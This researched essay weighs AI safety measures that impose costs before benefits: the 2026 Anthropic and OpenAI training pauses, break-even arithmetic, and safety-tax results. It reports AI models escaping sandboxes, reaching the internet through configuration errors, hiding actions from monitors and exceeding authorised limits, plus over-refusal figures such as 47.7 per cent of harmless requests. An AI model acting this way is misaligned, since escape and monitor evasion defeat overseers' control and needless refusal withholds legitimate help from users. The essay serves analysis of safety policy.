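# AI safety measures that make things worse before they make them better

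## What does it mean for a safety measure to make things worse first?

In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress by January.

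Many AI safety measures require a company or a government to accept a loss now (of time, money, usefulness or sometimes safety itself), which it defends by pointing to the improvement the loss should help bring about. Surgeons and economic reformers defend their work in the same way, often rightly. But this defence is easy to make because nobody can check the future benefit yet. Testing it means asking what exactly got worse, compared with what, for how long and for whom.

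### Some terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program that produces predictions, text, code or images from inputs. Most models today learn to do this from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI, so a frontier model is roughly one of the best available at the time.

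Developers build such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns patterns from enormous amounts of data. This stage takes the most computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the next stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an honest and harmless assistant by rewarding good outputs. A company that delays pretraining therefore delays its whole next generation of models, though it can keep selling the current one.

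Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with what people intend and value. Whose intentions count (the developer's, the user's or society's) depends on the context, and Bengio and colleagues leave it open. A safeguard is a measure against harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. Safeguards matter most where alignment is doubtful, because a good filter blocks harmful requests even when the model would have answered them.

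Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Much of the case for slowing down now rests on that possibility.

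### Interim measures and end states

An interim measure is a constraint that its makers intend to keep only until society or technology reaches a better condition, called the end state, which the measure should help bring about. A measure without an end state may still be good, but its makers cannot defend its drawbacks as temporary.

Proposals for slowing AI differ in how clearly they define when the slowdown would end. Kaplan discusses one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which each company would adopt limits on how capable its models may become. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of a temporary pause so that social structures and alignment research can "keep up". This wording, quoted in the blog post *Anthropic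 self-improvement, pause* (2026), is much looser because it gives no test for whether they have kept up.

The end state can also be political. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland would resume development only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the American lead allows. Someone who also wants a pause but hopes to end it on a technical result would lift it at a different time.

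### Worse than before, or worse than without

The baseline is what would have happened without the measure. The dip is the period when outcomes under the measure are worse than the baseline. The break-even point comes after the dip ends, when later gains have offset the entire loss from the dip.

These definitions compare two courses of events over the same years. In everyday talk, people tend to compare this year with last year. When things are changing fast, the two kinds of comparison can lead to opposite conclusions.

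Anthropic's delay is an example. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated a few weeks earlier that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay leaves the current models on sale. A customer in January 2027 therefore still has everything she had in November, but compared with the baseline, she will probably wait longer for the next model and for whatever she would have done with it.

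Comparing risk before and after a safety measure usually makes the measure look worse than it is. Suppose a danger stands at 10 on an agreed scale, and would rise to 30 without the measure but only to 20 with it. The measure prevents half of the increase and at no point makes things worse than they would have been without it. Yet anyone who compares the danger only with its starting level will call the measure a failure, because the danger has doubled.

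People who assess regulation professionally use the baseline. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has graded American agencies' regulatory analyses since 2008. It checks whether each analysis describes the likely state of the world without federal intervention, now and in the future. Bengio and colleagues similarly define the "marginal risk" of releasing a model as the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

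The drawback is that nobody observes a baseline. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on the Anthropic announcement, points out that no outsider saw the original November date, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the departure from it. The writer still believes there was a delay, because the company had also disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That seems a fair reading. It establishes that there was a delay, but outsiders have to take the company's word for how long it was.

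The effect of a measure can also be shorter or longer than the measure itself. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the postponement, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training each new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies this rule in a forecasting model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new frontier model, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already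 in use, which is only slightly behind. These figures come from one forecasting model of a process that nobody has yet seen run its course, and the exact ratio matters less than the fact that the delay and the wait differ in length.

Competitors complicate the comparison further, because they may act differently with the measure than without it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would carry on at the same speed and close the gap. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind now and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The estimate could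 easily be off, but it is more careful than assuming that Chinese developers' speed would stay the same.

### What gets worse during the dip

With some safety measures, people give up one good for another, accepting slower progress, less revenue or a less useful product now in the hope of more safety later. Anthropic's delay is an example, at least by the company's account. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position.

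To judge a measure that makes things worse first, we have to decide how many months of delay we would accept for a given reduction in risk. Two people can agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree about the measure, because one has a sick relative waiting for a drug that AI might help find and the other thinks mostly about catastrophe.

In other cases, a measure first reduces the very thing it is meant to improve. Surgery is meant to heal a patient, but for some hours it puts her in more danger than she would have been in without it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents, disclosed by several developers in 2026, in which their models broke into real organisations during tests of hacking ability. The tests were meant to find out how dangerous the models were, but for a time the testing was itself a source of danger.

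When a safety measure reduces safety at first, its harm and benefit are both changes in risk, so comparing them doesn't require deciding how much money a reduction in risk is worth. The dispute is over facts and probabilities, which makes it simpler in that respect. But early results are less useful for judging whether the measure is working. If a measure costs money and is meant to reduce risk, its makers have reason to worry when they are spending money and risk isn't falling. If the plan predicts that risk will rise at first, they would see a rise whether the plan was working or failing. And if the measure ends halfway, society has been exposed to the added danger without getting any of the reduction.

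A pause costs the company that pauses some revenue, and it may also raise the risk if a less careful rival takes the lead in the meantime. Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development partly because of a version of this concern, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Whether a given pause also reduces safety therefore depends on what rivals do, whatever its supporters intend.

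### The reverse pattern

Other measures help now and harm later. The classic statement comes from Jay Forrester, an engineer turned management professor at MIT who built computer simulations of companies, cities and eventually the world economy. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that a policy that improves a system within five to ten years usually degrades it after ten, and that policies that bring lasting improvement may make it worse at first.

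Forrester's main example is cheap housing in a poor city district. New housing relieves crowding, so more people with low incomes move in, until they outnumber the available jobs and living standards fall back to where they were. The buildings also occupy land that employers might have used. Forrester recommended the opposite policy, fewer old dwellings and more land for industry, and accepted that a housing shortage would follow. In one of his world simulations, technology halves the pollution from industry. This delays collapse by 20 years, but the population is 25 per cent larger by then, so more people suffer it.

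These results come from simulations whose structure Forrester chose himself, and "usually" is a strong claim to base on them. He also words one claim more strongly than the other, saying that short-run improvement *usually* leads to long-run harm but that long-run improvement only *may* begin with a loss. Even if he was right about both, a measure's early harm wouldn't show that it will help later, because many policies hurt at first and keep hurting.

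### A worked example

Suppose that a measure makes welfare 2 units lower than it would otherwise have been in each of the first 3 years, and 1 unit higher in each year after that. The dip ends after year 3, but by then the losses total 6 units. Gains of 1 unit a year take 6 years to offset them, so the break-even point is the end of year 9.

Now suppose the gain has only an even chance of occurring, and otherwise things return to the baseline. The expected gain is then half a unit a year, so making up the initial loss takes 12 years and the expected break-even point moves to year 15.

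| End of year | Running total if the gain arrives | Expected running total at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 9 | 0 | −3 |
| 12 | +3 | −1.5 |
| 15 | +6 | 0 |

If a safety measure causes a loss L each year for T years and then, with probability p, a gain G each year, its expected break-even point is T + LT/(pG). When L is twice G, extending the losses from three years to four moves the break-even point from year 9 to year 12 if the gain is certain, and from year 15 to year 20 if it has a 50% chance of arriving.

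The expected total breaks even in year 15, but no actual course of events does. The measure either succeeds and recovers the 6 lost units by year 9, or fails and never recovers them. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that failure means a return to the baseline. If the measure instead stays in force after failing and keeps losing 2 units a year, then at even odds the expected total falls by half a unit a year after year 3 and never recovers. Waiting longer would help only if the chance of success exceeded two in three.

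A sum of this kind doesn't show who bears the losses. The people who lose during the first three years need not be the ones who gain from year 4 onwards, and some of them may be dead by then. Firms do not share the costs evenly either. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* remarks that an industry-wide pause would be convenient for a company with billions in revenue that would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. The sum also leaves out rights. If the 2 units a year came from jailing innocent people, many would say that no gain in year 10 could make the measure acceptable.

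Some losses cannot be made up later. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If a measure added a 5 per cent chance of such an outcome in each of its three bad years, there would be about a 14 per cent chance of losing both the later gains and the baseline. Entering that risk as a somewhat larger number in the first three years would misdescribe it, because the whole method assumes that there will be a year 9.

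## What have recent AI pauses and held-back releases cost?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted training or held back models they could have sold. Both say this set them back against competitors. They measure the setback in weeks and months, rarely in money, and their own statements are the only evidence for most of the benefits they claim.

| Company | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
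| Anthropic | Release of the Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Part of its reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation of models | November to January at the earliest |
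| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | First 14 days after training |

### Anthropic

Anthropic has come closest to estimating its loss in the case of Mythos, a model it had called too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches quotes an October post on X in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His estimate depends on a guess about what customers and rivals would have done if Mythos had gone on sale in February. The benefit is even harder to measure, because it consists of attacks that didn't happen. It was also incomplete, since an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according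 to Tech Trenches.

The pretraining delay is shorter, but Amodei calls it substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months, ABC News reports. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A delay also loses more progress when development is faster. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. At those rates, six lost weeks equal about 8 to 18 weeks of progress at the old pace. The true loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

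In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model works, so whoever steals them has the model. Tech Trenches found this disclosure among the risk factors, where Anthropic also warned that its precautions might reduce revenue and let competitors' models improve faster than its own. Companies list remote risks in such documents too, so we can't tell from the warning how large the loss was. It is still better evidence than an essay, because Anthropic gave it to people who were deciding whether to buy its shares.

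The losses from the hold on releases are harder to estimate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers (filters that recognise dangerous requests), and that some launches have slipped. The company also postponed its own staff's full use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. These delays can slow research as well as sales, because Anthropic's researchers rely on its models.

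Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing the result as "costly delays", and notes that Anthropic has kept updating Mythos and Fable, its top models. Tech Trenches dates the latest updates to 9 November, seven weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The hold must therefore apply to only some newer models. Outsiders cannot work out the cost without knowing which models are held back and what they would have earned.

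Anthropic has also given up some of its researchers' time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company first moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If they stay in their new jobs after January, the company's work on capabilities will suffer for much longer than six weeks.

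Amodei also gives a figure for what Anthropic gained, which is more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed in its internal systems. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't separate trivial faults from serious ones. Mathur also reports Amodei saying that AI tools are finding flaws on this scale across the industry. If so, companies that did not pause are finding them too, and Anthropic would probably have found many of the 18,000 on its original timetable, so only the rest are a gain from the delay.

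The case is better for the highly restricted computing clusters that Anthropic has set up to train and run its most sensitive models. Thieves can target a model's weights as soon as training begins, so it makes sense to build the defences first. Anthropic also describes work on alignment, the other purpose of the delay, but no results so far. It is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning tasks, and before using a major new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make a model harder to monitor. The delay is still running, so it would be early to expect a measured improvement.

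For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable, though alignment and security work may go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, and an agency could lengthen that wait substantially. He proposes a waiting period rather than a ban on all use of AI in AI research because a ban would stop routine uses as well as dangerous ones, and AI companies have for years used AI for jobs such as writing code to filter data.

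How much a wait holds back capability researchers depends on how often new models arrive. Opus 5.5 and the November updates came out 48 days apart. If both had triggered the rule, and if release dates are a fair guide to when training ended, a 14-day wait would have kept researchers off the newest model for a little under a third of those 48 days, and a 60-day wait for all of them.

### OpenAI

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for models close to deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The cost is hard to estimate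 because a company that stops training still has to pay for its computers but can use them for other work, including safety tests.

The September pause is the best documented. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed.

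During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) try to break out of their restricted environments. Some got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The company patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

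Outsiders can confirm part of this. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much popular web software, and attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's machines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that updated versions of Brotli and a public record of the flaw have since been released. This is the clearest benefit of any pause in the table, and much of it went to people with no connection to OpenAI. It is less certain that the company's own systems are now secure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards,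 but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI describes the effect of its pause only as "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Eleven days is not much, but the pause covered internal use of the most capable models as well as training, so researchers also had to work without those models.

KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, and that in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Shelving a model can cost more than delaying it, because the company may never earn anything from it. But OpenAI could reuse what it had learned, and by mid-November Google was comparing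 its own models with another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI therefore lost less than the shelved model's full value, though only OpenAI could estimate how much less. Keeping the model from the public reduced the damage it could do by exceeding its authority, but we can only guess how much damage it would have done.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI issued *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. OpenAI presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposes requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. It would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it promises to publish its own progress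 on that measure even though competitors could learn from it.

That promise has a small downside. The rest of the statement has had none so far, because it doesn't stop any training or withhold any model. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that they set no numerical threshold, no timeline and no body to enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman say they want shared standards because OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules, and a careful company may lose ground to a careless one.

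### What rivals and investors did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and replaced one introduced only on 1 October. Google had its own safety incidents to disclose that autumn. It says that Neon has the same protections against severe misuse as the larger model, Carbon, and passed 99.2 per cent of an internal honesty test. Constantin notes that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap, a day before Amodei asked Congress to limit how fast AI can improve AI.

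Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, compared with 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures come from Google's own comparison, reported in Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*. Opus 5.5 did better than Neon on two of the individual tests, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0.

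The dates don't support attributing the two-point gap to Anthropic's caution. Opus 5.5 was eight weeks old when Neon appeared, and newer models usually score higher. The pretraining delay can't have contributed, because even if Anthropic had begun pretraining a model in November, it would not have been on sale by the 18th. The hold on releases might have contributed, if Anthropic had a better model ready and kept it back. The pretraining delay will affect the rankings only when the next generation would otherwise have arrived, and by then its effect will be hard to separate from everything else that has changed.

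Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, gaining 15.9 per cent on 30 November to reach $106.45. The company had listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Scripps News puts its value at $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. The Straits Times reports that the shares dipped below their offer price of $83 in the week before the essay.

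The rise in Anthropic's share price shows that the essay did not alarm investors, but it doesn't show that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost", as Tech Trenches concludes. The same writer points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its share indexes at the close of trading that day, which obliged the many funds that copy those indexes to buy. Investors had also known since October, from the prospectus, that Anthropic was delaying a model by more than a month, so the share price may already have reflected most of the bad news.

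### Are the pauses too short to matter?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is so short that it hardly counts. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress takes place during the waits. Six waits would then delay that point by 84 days. He considers these assumptions generous and adds that six generations may be far too many. With three, the delay would be 42 days.

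Gould and Bostock's forecasting model gave an even lower figure for the same rule, 37 days. The longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require would have a larger effect. Häggström's multiplication gives 360 to 540 days for it, while Gould and Bostock's model gives 126 days for a 60-day wait.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. By Häggström's calculation, which favors the policy, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would provide about a year to a year and a half. The 14 days and the six weeks both fall far short of Amodei's figure by any method of counting.

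Amodei himself calls the wait a first small step and an experiment, says that it may grow longer, and argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. That benefit is modest, since the model can start two weeks later. But even a short pause can be useful if people use it for a task they can finish in that time. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, its testers found holes through which agents could reach the internet. People can patch software in a short pause, but they can't work out how to align a system more capable than its makers, so the length of the pause matters a great deal for alignment.

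Häggström would answer that a short pause is the wrong remedy anyway. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop rather than slow down. After Amodei's September essay, he described the proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he thought 85 was more accurate.

Slowing down helps if researchers come to understand AI better in the meantime, and Amodei believes that they are doing so. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models. The two men therefore disagree partly about how much researchers can learn from today's models before they build the next ones. The pauses so far offer little evidence on that question, because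 the improvements the companies have reported are mostly in security.

They also disagree about whether a company should delay without its competitors. Häggström notes that Amodei wants a delay of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt it without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström finds this indefensible, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He favours an approach its supporters call SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against.

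The principle is hard to reject as Häggström states it. But it applies only if stopping unilaterally would delay the catastrophe, and Amodei fears that doing so would let someone worse take the lead. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter TheZvi, replies that Amodei never explains why he believes this, or why he is confident that Anthropic would notice if it were false. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant country and company. His answer would show how much he opposes stopping because of rivals, and how much because of the benefits he expects from AI.

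### Can anyone outside check them?

Tech Trenches makes a different complaint, that outsiders wouldn't know if a company announced these measures and then didn't follow them. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start pretraining, and which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches finds no mention in Amodei's essay of anyone checking that the 14-day rule is followed or publishing a log of who used the new model for what.

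The unclear line between the two kinds of research is a weakness. Making a model better at following instructions can count as alignment, but it also makes the model more useful to the people building the next one, so a researcher could honestly classify the same experiment as either kind.

Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to come close to a product launch or financing event, though it acknowledges that this proves nothing about motive. Even the pattern is weak evidence, because a company that releases models every few weeks and is preparing a share offering in the same year has few weeks that aren't close to one or the other.

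For verification, Amodei proposes letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to do this, and The Straits Times reports that it agreed in October to an assessment by METR. The idea is good in principle, but according to Tech Trenches, METR's published review ran from 12 August to 29 October. It therefore ended before the month in which pretraining was supposed to start and cannot confirm that pretraining didn't start then. Mowshowitz adds that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets to protect, and he says that giving outsiders free access turns out to be expensive and annoying.

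## Do the performance costs of safeguards shrink over time?

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the loss of usefulness, accuracy, speed or money that a safeguard causes. Researchers measure it by the number of harmless requests a model refuses (over-refusal), the points it loses on tests of ability, or the extra computation it needs. Several of these numbers have fallen a long way since 2025, though sometimes one fell while another rose.

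Researchers disagree about whether the tax could ever reach zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, advises measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that a loss is unavoidable, because the results depend on how researchers train and test the model. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question open by defining the tax on reasoning ability as the drop in a model's score after safety training, or zero if the score does not fall.

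Researchers can observe the baseline in this case because they keep a copy of the model from before its safety training and give both versions the same tests.

### One safeguard in two versions

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are programs that screen users' requests to Claude and its answers, mainly for information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To build them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and the blocked content includes ways to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote sample requests and answers of each kind, and the team had these translated and reworded for variety.

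The team trained one classifier on these samples to check requests and another to check answers. The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer before it is finished.

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then lengthened the list of harmless topics, varied the training samples more and adjusted the score thresholds that trigger the classifiers. With the same weapons constitution, refusals dropped to about 1.74 per cent. A version covering only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, even though the team had switched to a smaller model for the classifiers.

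In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began their redesign of the system by replacing its two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. The single classifier protected better but needed 50 per cent more computation.

They then put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it, which reads everything and passes on only about a tenth. Because this first classifier never refuses anything, it can flag too much without annoying users. Finally, they replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates as it writes. They estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

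| Design | Computation (older design = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, two classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a larger drop in refusals than the table shows. It compares the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, a drop of 87 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, so the redesign reduced refusals by about a third. Most of the 87 per cent probably reflects differences in settings and constitutions between the classifiers that produced the two starting figures. The last step raised refusals slightly, from 0.036 to 0.050 per cent,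 but reduced computation by a factor of eight.

That saving is real, but the announcement's figures for it are also hard to compare. Anthropic says that the added cost fell from 23.7 per cent to roughly 1 per cent. The first figure is a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second is a share of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage. The table compares the classifiers directly with one another, and by that measure the cost fell by a factor of almost 29. Testers found serious weaknesses less often in the new system than in the old one, so the saving did not come from weaker protection.

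An average refusal rate is a poor measure of how safeguards affect people who ask about chemistry for work. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably among chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. The figures also leave out the delay when a company waits for a filter to become good enough, as Anthropic has been doing by holding back some new models.

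### Reasoning ability lost in training

Safety training alters the same weights that store a model's ability to do mathematics or write code, whereas a filter leaves the model unchanged.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. They did this once with refusals that followed a short, fixed line of thought (DirectRefusal) and once with responses that included long reasoning (SafeChain). They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

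| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal made the model very safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Reasoning training had made the model much less safe, so part of the safety tax comes from repairing that damage.

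Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Within four months, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reported a method that largely avoided it on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training sets 16 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA update sets 8,000, because it builds its changes from one column and one row. Such updates made the models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to the original, with slight losses on some tests. The method worked less well on ordinary chat models, which suggests that its success depends on what a model has to preserve.

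Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the training examples instead. They suspected that models lose ability when trained on text unlike their own, so they first had the model rephrase the examples in its own words. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal, a set of safety examples, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. With the rephrased examples, accuracy reached 48.7 per cent, recovering about three quarters of the loss, while the average safety score fell from 99.5 to 96.3. On STAR-1, another set, rephrasing recovered only a fifth of the loss.

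The best result so far is from Sun and colleagues in November 2026. During training, they repeatedly calculate which small change to the weights would make the model safer and which would make it reason better. When the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, if the safety change is (−1, 2) and the reasoning change is (1, 0), they apply (0, 2) for safety. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for very small steps.

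After safety training, the average score of a 7-billion-weight model fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while that of a 14-billion-weight model rose from 73.4 to 73.8. Some individual test scores changed more than the averages, and the smaller model fell by 6 points on one coding test. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent.

Much of the performance loss had shifted to over-refusal. Before safety training, the 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7 per cent of a set of harmless requests. Afterwards it refused 47.7 per cent, or 22.3 per cent if Sun and colleagues also trained it to answer harmless requests that look harmful. The high reasoning score seems to belong to the version that refused 47.7 per cent, since the safety scores reported beside it are identical to that version's. These percentages can't be compared with the 0.05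 per cent for Anthropic's classifiers, because the test includes many requests meant to look suspicious, which ordinary users rarely send. But they show that a model can keep nearly all its reasoning ability and still become less useful.

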